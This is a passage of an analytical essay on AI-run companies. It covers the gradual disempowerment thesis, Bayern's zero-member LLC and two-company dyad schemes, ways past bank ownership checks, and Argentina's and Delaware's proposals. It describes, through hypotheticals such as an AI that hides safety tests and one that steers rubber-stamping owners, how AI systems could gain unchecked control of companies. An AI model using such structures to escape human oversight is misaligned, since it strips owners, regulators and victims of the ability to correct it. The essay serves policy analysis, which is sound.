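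Supporters of a special form can reply that a duty that begins at registration is easy to apply, whereas if the duty begins when an AI "makes the decisions", any owner can claim that she makes them herself. Marta, for example, approves each week's orders with one click, and a regulator would struggle to prove that she never reads them. But registration solves this only for companies that register. If Nay is right that several states already let an AI operate an ordinary LLC, an owner can get limited liability there without the log or the capital requirement, and so has less reason to use Delaware's sandbox.

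Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption of A-corps will not be enough. Their resource constraint thesis also depends on more than voluntary adoption, since an AI that can rent computing power through a careless human's account has much less reason to protect an A-corp's certificate. A-corps therefore need a legal mandate, probably one that also binds the firms that sell computing power and banking services to AI agents, which would be much more regulation than Milei offered investors in June.

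## The case that control matters more than legal status

Harari and Milei disagree about whether the law should recognise AI-run companies, but both think the answer matters a great deal. Other writers think that AI systems, or the few people who own them, could gain most of the power in a society without any change in the law on personhood. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues this by asking why economies and governments serve ordinary people.

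People deliberately influence companies and governments by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence comes more from a less visible source, which is that economies and states have never been able to work without them. Cafés sell coffee to ordinary customers because those customers have money, and they have it mainly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

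States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

If AI does most of the work, and the companies that use it pay most of the taxes, governments lose much of their practical reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. This can happen without any AI seeking power, as long as companies and officials keep choosing whatever works better and costs less.

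### A factory with three owners

Suppose three siblings own the factory that makes Marta's bicycle lights. It employs 200 people, and the government taxes wages and profits at 25%. The siblings then put an AI system in charge of design, purchasing, scheduling and the robots on the factory floor, and they keep only 20 workers. Sales and the cost of materials stay the same.

| Per year | Before | After |
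|---|---|---|
| Wages | $10 million | $1 million |
| Payments for AI and robots | none | $4 million |
| Profit before tax | $2 million | $7 million |
| Tax on wages | $2.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Tax on profit | $0.5 million | $1.75 million |

The workers used to provide five-sixths of the tax that the government collected from the factory, and now they provide one-eighth. The total has fallen from $3 million to $2 million, just as 180 people need support. (The AI supplier also pays tax, but perhaps in another country.)

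Next, the AI recommends paying for a campaign to cut the tax on profits to 15%. Before automation, that cut would have saved the company $200,000 a year, but now it would save $700,000. The siblings approve the campaign, as they approve everything the AI recommends. Its advice has made them rich, and they no longer employ anyone who could check it. If the campaign succeeds, the company will have more money for the next one, while lower tax revenue will leave the government with less to support the people who lost their jobs.

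Kulveit and colleagues expect economic and political losses to reinforce each other in this way. They point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. If the government responded by taxing the company and supporting its former workers, the workers would depend on the government for their income, and the government would depend on the company for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost their leverage over the economy now need the state to keep acting in their interests, and the state has gained leverage over them.

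Like Marta's shop, the factory could go through all of this under human owners, so a ban on AI personhood would not apply. Similarly, legislators might still pass the laws while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean.

### A few human owners

It isn't obvious who has gained power at the factory, because the AI makes the decisions but the siblings receive the profits. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho would focus on the people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he retells a television story in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. He suggests that the yogurt is the human elite that AI will create, though most viewers would take it to be AI itself. He sees the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI".

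The siblings may not belong to that elite for long. Carvalho expects AI companies to exploit what economists call a hold-up problem, which arises when one firm has reorganised itself around another's product and can't easily do without it. The siblings have dismissed 180 workers and can't quickly rebuild that workforce. If their AI supplier raises its price from $4 million to $9 million, their profit falls back to its original $2 million, and the whole gain from automation goes to the supplier's owners.

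Carvalho describes several ways those owners could turn wealth into political power. They could lobby, reward friendly politicians and pay for persuasion. As income tax revenue fell and welfare claims rose, the government would have to strike a deal with the AI sector over taxes, which would give the sector a say in what the government funds. The owners could also punish opponents by denying them access to the leading AI models or quietly giving them worse ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if most income went to the owners of capital and land, other people would find it increasingly hard to regain influence through work.

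Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. The hold-up problem depends on a shortage of suppliers, and he accepts that cheap AI would weaken it. He thought cheap AI had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-source model R1. If the siblings can switch to a cheap rival, their supplier can't charge $9 million. But the 180 workers have still lost their jobs. Carvalho thinks the end of mutual dependence between owners and workers would be dangerous even with cheap AI, because elites would have less reason to support public education or a basic income.

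A disagreement between the owners and the AI can show which of the two accounts applies. Suppose the siblings want to retire on the profits, but the AI recommends reinvesting every dollar. If they overrule it, they are still in charge, and the worry is about rich people with a powerful tool. If they give way year after year because they can't judge the advice, the AI has de facto control. The first situation could turn into the second without anyone noticing when it happened. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological change, as when England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs.

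The two accounts call for different laws. If the danger is a small group of owners, a ban on AI personhood would not address it. Neither would a rule that every AI-run company must have a responsible human, because a billionaire owner would willingly take that role. Carvalho relies mainly on competition policy and changes to political institutions. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, would also spread the gains from AI more widely, because they expect inequality to threaten democracy through both elite influence and public discontent.

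If the danger is that humans stop making the decisions, breaking up large companies is not enough, because the owners of a thousand small ones could all approve whatever their AI recommends. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI-generated revenue. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. An oversight rule would need measures like these to be useful, because owners could comply by signing everything. A regulator would learn more from how often owners reject the AI's recommendations than from their signatures.

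Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

### Whether voters would keep control

Arbel and colleagues' first reply to the charge that their A-corps could hasten this loss of power is that the returns from automating human labour "will flow *somewhere*". Without A-corps, there is a good chance that the returns will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax the assets of A-corps and share the money, either with people who lose their jobs or with everyone. Such a tax might even do less economic damage than a tax on people, who may work less when their pay is taxed more.

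This is a fair reply to anyone who blames A-corps in particular, because the siblings' factory is an ordinary company and leads to the same result. But it doesn't show that the money will reach the people who need it. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that where the gains will go is a hard economic question, and sharing them depends on a government that wants to share them.

Their second reply is that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it built a record of trustworthy behaviour. But Kulveit and colleagues already accept that people might go on voting; they doubt that the votes would still have much effect. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, similarly says in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that elections, courts and the right to strike could all formally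 survive yet stop restraining an elite that no longer needs human labour.

A simple inequality shows where they disagree. Suppose that a government would gain $G$ by ignoring its citizens on some question. It would lose $V$ at the next election, and it would lose $L$ through strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who refuse to cooperate. It listens to its citizens when

$$V + L > G.$$

Everyone in this debate expects automation to reduce $L$. The argument by Arbel and colleagues works only if $V$ is large enough without $L$. Kulveit and colleagues think $V$ would shrink too, because a government loses less by rolling back civil liberties when it doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes and AI can do much of the policing. So the reply assumes what Kulveit and colleagues doubt, at least for a future in which AI has replaced most human labour.

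But they haven't proved that $V$ depends on $L$. Retired people do little paid work and can't threaten to strike, yet Carvalho thinks the political consequences would stop any American government from ending Social Security, the public pension system. This is some evidence that votes give people power even when they can't withhold labor, but it's imperfect because retired people live among workers who expect to claim the same pensions one day.

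Oil states are the closest test of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its citizens' work, and the results are mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their work. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political say. These two countries are a better warning than a poor country would be, because they suggest that a government can share its wealth without sharing power. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives the counterexample of Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

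Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The same reasoning supports part of Arbel and colleagues' reply. Voters can pass these laws now because they still have both their votes and their economic leverage, but they may not be able to after automation.

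People may also resist sooner and more strongly than in the gloomier accounts. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have historically organised, fought back and changed the course of new technologies. The 180 workers dismissed from the factory would have votes, free time and a grievance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth against it and governments to use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Neither side estimates how strong the opposition would be, so Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain but doesn't show that people would win.

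### What legal status still decides

The debate over legal personhood still matters even if AI systems can gain power without it, because legal status affects whether humans can take that power back.

The siblings still have the legal powers they have stopped using. At any time they could take the money out, sell the machines and close the company, leaving the AI with nothing. Arbel and colleagues accept that the owner of an A-corp could do the same if its AI began to pursue goals of its own. If the law let the AI own the factory, the AI would keep the buildings and the bank account after all three siblings had left. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves", in which case no human would have unused legal powers to fall back on.

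Access to the courts makes a similar difference. An AI that runs an ordinary company can already have the company sue a supplier or challenge a fine, as long as the owners don't object, but those claims belong to the company. If the siblings replaced the AI with a rival system, the old AI could not sue them for breach of contract or ask a judge to stop them. Even in an A-corp, an AI manager that lost control to another AI would have no legal remedy, because the law would not recognise it apart from the company. An AI person could claim a share of the profits it had earned, or contest its own removal. It might lose, but the siblings would have to win a lawsuit to replace it, whereas now they can do so without going to court.

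The power to withdraw loses value as the owners come to depend on the AI. If rebuilding a human workforce would take two years without profit, replacing the AI would cost the siblings $14 million before tax. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI-run companies would face the same problem on a larger scale if it considered closing them. Refusing personhood to AI therefore preserves a right that humans may find too expensive to use. It doesn't preserve even that right if company law already lets a company continue after its last human owner has gone.

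## Whether existing law already lets an AI control a company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already lets someone form an LLC, put a program in charge of it and then leave, and that the company can carry on indefinitely with no members (owners). The program doesn't become a legal person, but it controls one, because the company does whatever the program decides and can buy a house, sign a contract or sue.

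The idea of a company that owns itself predates Bayern's work. In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares. Bayern proposed an easy way to get a similar result. He chose the LLC because its owners write most of its rules themselves, in a private contract called the operating agreement. Corporations are less flexible, and their managers must be human, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*.

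### Four steps and the rules behind them

Bayern defended the procedure most fully in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, or RULLCA, a model statute that more than twenty states have used as the basis for their own LLC laws. If Marta wanted to leave her bicycle-light shop to its AI, she would do the following:

1. Marta forms an LLC with herself as the only member. Section 201 requires her to file a short certificate with the state, but she can keep the operating agreement private.
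2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the AI decides. Section 110(a)(3) lets the agreement govern the company's activities and how it conducts them.
3. She transfers the money, the stock and the software to the company. Section 402 recognises that people can put property into an LLC.
4. She withdraws, and nobody replaces her. Under section 701(a)(3) the company would dissolve after 90 consecutive days without members, so her operating agreement has to cancel that rule.

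Bayern thinks she can cancel the 90-day rule because it is not on section 110(c)'s list of rules that an operating agreement may not change. (These are the 2006 section numbers; the 2013 revision has the list in section 105(c).) New York's statute, which he quotes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, allows a company without members to exist for 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. Virginia has no default time limit.

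The second step builds on a kind of contract that business owners already sign, which pays them according to a formula. A court will enforce the result even if software did the calculation and no human followed every detail. Bayern extends this to all of a company's decisions. A court must be able to verify what the program decided, but the program doesn't need to be intelligent. His colleague Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a careful founder can make the company's agreement as precise as necessary.

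The design also avoids a problem in the law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, only a person can be an agent in this sense, so Marta's AI can't be one. Under Bayern's scheme, the AI doesn't have to be an agent, because the operating agreement makes the AI's output the company's own decision.

The third step is harder now than when Bayern described it. He assumed that the founder could give the company the program and any intellectual property in it, but many AI agents now run on models that a developer owns and rents out by subscription. Marta can transfer her stock and her bank balance, but not the model. The developer would have no claim on the shop's money, but it could stop the shop from making decisions by ending the subscription, and no member would be left to choose a replacement. A founder who foresaw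 this could use a model that anyone may download and run, or write instructions for switching suppliers into the operating agreement.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a critic of Bayern, thinks the fourth step fails. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he argued that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. Much of his case, as Bayern recounts it, rests on statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and its legislature used human pronouns for managers. RULLCA refers to companies run by members or by managers, and a company run by software seems to be neither.

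Bayern has good answers to most of this. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute deals with companies that have no members. The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. RULLCA defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, whoever runs it.

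He also points out that several legislatures have already accepted companies without members. RULLCA lets a lawyer form a "shelf" LLC, which has no members until a client needs it, and its drafters included this deliberately. Virginia also allows this, and North Carolina removed its requirement that a new LLC have at least one member.

These examples support Bayern's case less than his argument about definitions does. A shelf company is set up to get its first owner later. The 90-day rule, in Bayern's illustration, gives a dead couple's children time to decide whether to take over the family LLC. In both cases the law lets a company go without an owner temporarily, but Bayern needs it to let a company do so permanently. In 2014 he conceded that the drafters might have left the 90-day rule off the list by mistake. The 2013 revision makes that less likely, because the drafters commented that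 all the dissolution rules are optional except those on dissolution by a court or by the state. But they didn't say that a founder could extend the 90 days indefinitely.

LoPucki called Bayern's reading "questionable" under both New York's statute and the uniform act, citing Scherer's view that an LLC can exist only briefly without members. His doubt deserves some weight because he takes the danger of algorithmic entities very seriously and had no obvious reason to play down a way of creating them.

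Scherer objects more broadly that courts would reject the scheme as absurd, even if the wording allows it. Bayern accepts that a court should avoid a literal reading that leads to bad results, but he thinks novelty alone isn't a good enough reason to reject one. He imagines an LLC under a robot's control that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. They have lost nothing, so it isn't clear what claim they could bring. It's also unclear whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money if the court dissolved the company. Bayern adds that lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a dubious loophole, and now nobody objects to them.

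The neighbours are convenient opponents for Bayern because they have no real grievance, unlike the customers whose garages burned. But challenging the company's existence would not help those customers much. Dissolution only begins the winding up, in which the company pays its debts out of its assets, and the shop would still have only $150,000. The customers would do better to sue Marta for her own negligence. Limited liability would not protect her from that claim, and Bayern wrote in 2014 that a court could hold a designer liable for setting an unreasonably dangerous system in motion.

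The state is a more likely challenger than either group. An operating agreement can't remove the state's power to dissolve a company, and Bayern accepts that a zero-member LLC would remain subject to regulation and lawsuits like any other. He claims only that no human inside the company would have to approve what it does.

### Routes that keep a member

Bayern has two replies to the objection that an LLC must have members. The first is to form two companies. Marta sets up LLC A and LLC B with the same AI in charge of both, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so neither breaks the 90-day rule, but neither has a human member. LoPucki doubts that the zero-member version works but accepts that this one would, and calls the pair a "dyad". Delaware's corporation law stops companies from voting shares they hold in themselves through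 a subsidiary. Typical LLC statutes have no such rule, and the scheme doesn't need either company to vote.

His other reply is to keep human members but make it almost impossible for them to act. In his most extreme example, a founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members of an LLC, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven refusals would block a change, and the founder pays twenty of the members to promise always to vote no. Four people who like the project could achieve the same result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

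In the simplest arrangement, Marta stays on as the sole member and lets the AI decide everything. Every state allows an LLC with one member, so the dispute over companies with no members doesn't arise. Bayern argues in his shorter article that her formal power to change the operating agreement makes little difference. But in the 2019 essay he calls the same arrangement "fragile", because a sole member can normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits.

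The right description depends on what else she has signed. Section 112(a) of RULLCA lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval for amendments. If the outsider is another company that the AI runs, Marta can't regain control without the AI's consent. She could also promise by contract not to intervene, and if she broke the promise, the AI could presumably have the company sue her.

But Marta would keep the right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, because RULLCA doesn't let an operating agreement take that right away. She could go to court if the AI started hiding safety tests from customers. In the dyad, only the other company would have that right, and the same AI runs it. This is the main practical difference between the two arrangements. A passive owner may never use the right, but a journalist or prosecutor can find her and ask why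 she hasn't.

### From law reviews to *Science*

The argument reached a wider audience in 2023, when *Science* published *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* by Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Nay, who later promoted Delaware's AIC. They argued that entities which no human directs may soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject. They favoured giving AI a legal form over banning it, as advocates of the AIC later did.

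*AIs could soon run businesses*, a Technical.ly article for general readers, claims that the LLC laws of several states do not require a human to oversee a company's operations. It also claims that some states allow an LLC with no human owner, for example when all the partners have died. It concedes that legislators probably weren't thinking of AI when they wrote these laws.

The first claim is safer, and it is enough for Marta's passive ownership. The second has the same problem as the family LLC. The law has to deal with the accidental death of every partner, but a founder who leaves on purpose is asking for something more. Gervais and Nay don't name a state or statute in the popular version, so readers can't check whether the states they mean allow a permanent vacancy or only a temporary one.

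Some legislatures have since moved towards allowing businesses run by software, which weakens the objection that they never intended this. Vermont passed a law in 2018 for LLCs that use blockchain technology for some or all of their governance. Reyes reported in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021) that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. In Wyoming, an LLC can declare itself a decentralised autonomous organisation. A clinic at Brooklyn Law School has explored whether an AI could manage such an LLC or even be a member of it, according to *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025). Membership would be a much bigger step than management, because members own the LLC and current law doesn't let an AI own anything.

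A founder who follows Bayern's four steps today is relying on a reading of the statutes that no judge is known to have endorsed. In 2019, Bayern cited no ruling on a zero-member LLC under software control, and he expected some of the legal questions to stay open until people used such companies. Gervais and Nay's popular article cites no such ruling either. One favourable ruling could matter a great deal, because other states would normally apply the law of the state where the company was formed.

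### Getting past the bank

A company can exist in law and still be unable to do business. Marta's shop needs an address for legal papers, a tax number and a bank account, and someone will ask for a human's name when it tries to get several of these.

The address is the easiest part to arrange. Section 113(a) of RULLCA requires every LLC to keep an office and an agent in the state to receive legal documents, and Marta can pay a commercial firm to do this before she leaves. The AI then has to respond when a document arrives, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start who is authorized only to defend the company.

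The Internal Revenue Service asks most companies applying for a tax number to name a "responsible party", who must be a human with a tax number of their own. Marta can apply while she is still the owner. When she leaves, the company is supposed to report who has replaced her, but it has no human it can truthfully name.

A federal rule that took effect in 2018 requires banks to identify the humans who are a company's beneficial owners, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements*. These include people with large stakes and one individual with significant responsibility for running the company. A company with no owners could perhaps list no one with a large stake, but it would still have to name someone with responsibility for running it. LoPucki points out that an algorithmic entity could hire humans to open its accounts. But an employee who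 had no say in the business would be giving the bank false information by claiming to manage it.

These checks can miss Marta's departure because she can open the account honestly before she withdraws from the company. Until this year, the bank would have asked about ownership again each time the company opened another account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) removed that requirement on 13 February 2026, according to Goodwin Procter's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief Order on Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*. Banks must still check when a company first becomes a customer, and they may check again if something seems wrong, but a shop that keeps selling bicycle lights and paying its suppliers gives them little reason to.

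### The ownership register that lost most of its companies

A national register of owners, the kind of disclosure LoPucki favoured, could have closed some of this gap. Congress provided for one in the Corporate Transparency Act, passed on 1 January 2021. From January 2024, the Act's implementing rule required about 32 million companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. The rule would have applied to Marta's LLC, and she would have had to report her departure.

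After a series of court challenges, the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies in March 2025, and an interim rule on 26 March exempted all of them. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Only about 20,000 foreign companies still have to report, roughly one in 1,600 of those the original rule covered, and they don't have to name American owners.

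FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business Owners* (2026). The exemption applies regardless of a company's size or structure, although the Treasury describes the rule as relief for law-abiding small businesses that doesn't compromise national security. The paperwork probably did achieve little for a typical corner shop, but an LLC that Marta formed in Delaware and left to an AI would also have to report nothing. An Argentine automated company that registered to do business there would still have to report any foreign owners.

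The Act itself has not been repealed, and the law firm Butler Snow warns in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the change may not be permanent for American companies. A future Treasury might try to restore the requirement, although it would have to collect the information again. For now, the bank's questions are the main federal check on who is behind an ordinary American LLC, and those may also change. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN must by law revise the bank rule to fit the narrower register, although FinCEN still calls the check at account opening an important control.

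### How far digital currency avoids the banks

Bayern's original essay was about Bitcoin because Bitcoin offered a way to do without a bank. Any person or program with the right cryptographic key can send bitcoins. A program could sell data storage, collect the payments and use them to rent the computers it runs on. It could also pay people to install and refill vending machines.

This works only as long as customers and suppliers accept the same currency. It suits storage and computing power well, since a program can buy and sell both online. It would be harder for Marta's shop, because even if her customers paid in bitcoins, the battery factory and the courier might want dollars, and the tax office certainly would. To get dollars, the AI would have to find a human willing to convert the money or use an exchange, which in the United States has to check its customers much as a bank does.

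Gervais and Nay acknowledge that a program dealing only in digital currency is harder to regulate, but Bayern did not think it would be beyond the law's reach. A court that could gain access to the computers running the program could order the seizure of its keys, which let whoever holds them spend the money.

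## What the Argentine and Delaware bills would permit

The Argentine and Delaware bills explicitly address AI managers, whereas Bayern's four steps rely on gaps in laws written without AI managers in mind. Both bills are more cautious about ownership than Milei's talk of optional human shareholders suggests.

### Argentina's article 14

The Argentine government sent its bill to the Senate on 29 May 2026. The bill would replace the whole General Companies Law, and article 14 would create the automated company. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the article as covering companies "of any of the types" in the law. To qualify, a company must do its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation.

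An automated company is therefore an ordinary company that operates in a particular way. If Marta's shop were an Argentine corporation, it would become an automated company once the AI could run it without staff, and Marta would still hold the shares. The definition doesn't mention shareholders, so it doesn't support Milei's claim that human shareholders would be optional. The claim is true only in the sense that one company can own another. El Cronista reported that current law already allows this as long as humans represent the owner.

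The bill is less clear about whether directors must be human. "Ordinary operation" suggests tasks such as buying stock and answering complaints, so a lawyer could argue that article 14 lets companies automate routine business but not replace human directors. But the rest of the evidence suggests that directors need not be human. iProfesional reported that the bill would let companies use AI to make administrative decisions and did not specify that a human must be responsible. It also reported that University of Buenos Aires researchers who analysed the bill concluded that it even allowed boards made up of AI agents.

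The bill's general approach supports their reading. El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* explains that most of the bill's rules would apply only to matters a company's own articles did not cover, and that officials would have to interpret any restriction narrowly. Under such a law, not requiring human directors is much like allowing a company to have none. The original bill therefore probably did allow an all-AI board, though by omission rather than through anything in article 14's definition.

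Article 14 also makes the company liable, with its own assets, for damage its AI causes. This helps victims because the company can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but it gives them no one else to claim from once the company's money runs out. Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real* criticizes the bill for requiring no insurance, no audits and no record of how the AI reached its decisions. The iProfesional column *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* points out that human directors would owe duties of diligence and loyalty. A victim might be able to sue a director who neglected those duties.

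El Día Online reports a less noticed change that would let a company pursue several unrelated lines of business. An AI that had run out of customers for bicycle lights could invest the profits in farmland or a television station without forming a new company. This would remove one of the legal limits on reinvestment.

### The August amendment

The Senate committee began debating the bill on 24 June (Perfil, *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos*, 2026). The debate then stalled until the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). On 19 August, the party's Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them.

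Bullrich's announcement was less clear than the headlines about who must be responsible for an automated company. She promised "responsables físicos" (human beings), but she also said that the board should include at least one "persona jurídica" capable of controlling automated systems, which means a company or other entity, not a human. iProfesional reported that either a human or an entity would do. Bullrich may have misspoken, but if an entity is enough, the responsible person could be a consultancy with $5,000 in the bank, or even another automated company. Two automated companies could then sit on each other's boards, much like LoPucki's pair of LLCs that own each other. The existing rule that humans represent such entities might prevent this, if the new law keeps it.

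She also did not specify what the responsible person would have to do. If they only had to supervise the AI, the authorities would have someone to question, but Marta's customers would still be $250,000 short. Someone who had to cover that loss would want insurance or a large fee.

The bill has a separate form for blockchain-based DAOs in articles 258 to 265. According to MDZ, a DAO could run wholly autonomously under the rules in its founding document or its code. iProfesional treated Bullrich's announcement as covering DAOs, but its quotes from her mention only automated companies. If the final amendment leaves DAOs out, a founder who wants no responsible human could set up a DAO instead.

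The full Senate has probably not voted on the bill yet. In August, iProfesional expected no vote before the second week of September, and the bill isn't among the measures that Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) highlights from a later session. A rival bill from members of the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies but has "human responsibility" in its title.

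Some of the opposition to the government's bill is about provincial powers, not AI. At the August hearing that El Día Online covered, officials from La Pampa and La Rioja objected that the bill would take powers over company registration away from the provinces. The Corrientes senate made a similar complaint to the province's national senators in its *Resolución Nº 14*. The dispute over registries could therefore decide whether the proposal for automated companies passes.

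### Who owns and runs a Delaware AIC

The Delaware General Assembly's draft of 2 June creates a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state exempts approved businesses from some of its rules. It also creates the AIC, which each business in the trial must form.

Section 81-401 requires an AIC to have a single member, which can be a human or a Delaware company. But only an entity can apply to the sandbox, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. So while the trial lasts, Marta couldn't own an AIC directly. She would have to form an ordinary LLC to own it. The draft requires a human contact for the sandbox, but that person wouldn't have to own anything.

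Section 81-201 bars one AIC from being the member of another, which rules out the simplest version of LoPucki's pair. It doesn't mention indirect ownership, so an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that was the member of a second AIC. However, the committee that runs the sandbox would have to approve the second AIC and could refuse.

Bayern's method, in which the founder leaves an LLC with no members, would not work for Delaware's AIC. Under section 81-601, an AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that rule. So an AIC would be harder to turn into an ownerless company than the ordinary LLCs Bayern wrote about. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, acting outside its stated purpose or breaking the law.

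The member can also dissolve the company whenever she likes, but this power isn't on the list of rules that the operating agreement cannot change, so a founder could perhaps give it up in the agreement. Another section allows amendments to the agreement at any time, which might let her restore the power.

Section 81-301 requires the AI manager to make a signed record of every action it takes. The section also makes the AI a legal agent. Normally only a person can be one, so the draft defines "person" to include an AI when the word refers to the manager. This legal status is very limited, because the AI can act for the company but gains no right to own property, and under section 81-702 only the member can sue in the company's name. The Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY reported in *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits, which is more than the draft would give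 it.

In most companies, managers owe duties of loyalty and care to the business, but section 81-405 imposes them on the member, here Marta's LLC. The duty of care could require the LLC to monitor the AI, which would discourage an owner from approving everything without reading it. But only the member can sue on the company's behalf, so the LLC would have to sue itself to enforce the duty. Outsiders would probably first need to persuade a court to appoint a receiver.

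### What the AI knew and what it meant to do

A human can commit fraud only if she intends to deceive someone, and a court may struggle to say what an AI intended. Section 81-103 deals with this through two presumptions:

- The AI and the company know any fact that the AI holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training.
- The AI intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

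If a regulator had published a warning about the batteries before the AI bought them, and the warning was in the AI's training data, the company could hardly claim that it didn't know of the danger. The phrase "can derive" also covers dangers the AI hasn't read about, since a capable model might work out the danger from the battery's chemistry. Courts would have to decide how far a company should be responsible for what its AI could have worked out.

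These presumptions make it easier to win a case against the company but not against its owner. The owner is liable for fraud or a "willful violation of law" only if the owner used the AIC to commit it. The draft defines a willful violation broadly, to include conduct that the person should have known was of a prohibited kind. A prosecutor could argue that an owner with access to the AI's complete log should have known what was in it, but failing to read a log may not count as *using* the company to break the law.

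### Two years of trading

Section 81-203 lets an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not for profit, and exist indefinitely. The sandbox is much narrower, because a company can test its business there only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity. So an AIC apparently couldn't sell to consumers, and Marta's AI would have to sell its lights to bicycle shops instead.

Each test must finish within 24 months. The sandbox closes after 30 months, and the law expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. The sandbox committee would set a separate deadline for applications, although WHYY described the 30 months as the application period.

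A company can't grow very powerful in 24 months through ordinary profits. If the shop started with $150,000, earned 20% a year and kept everything, it would have $216,000 after two years. But the sandbox looks more like the first stage of a permanent law than a self-contained experiment, because some of the draft's rules make sense only if AICs outlast the trial. One rule cancels companies that haven't paid their annual tax for three years, which could never happen during the trial.

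### Who pays when the losses exceed the capital

Suppose the AIC has $150,000 in assets and no debts. It sells lights to bicycle shops, the batteries start fires in several cyclists' garages, and the cyclists win $400,000.

Under Section 81-303 alone, the cyclists would apparently get $150,000. The member doesn't owe the company's debts merely by being its member. It also can't be liable on the grounds that the AIC was its instrument or agent, provided that the company was "adequately capitalized" when the AI bought the batteries.

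But section 81-402 requires the member to keep adding money so that the company *stays* adequately capitalized. Among other tests, this means that

$$A > L + M,$$

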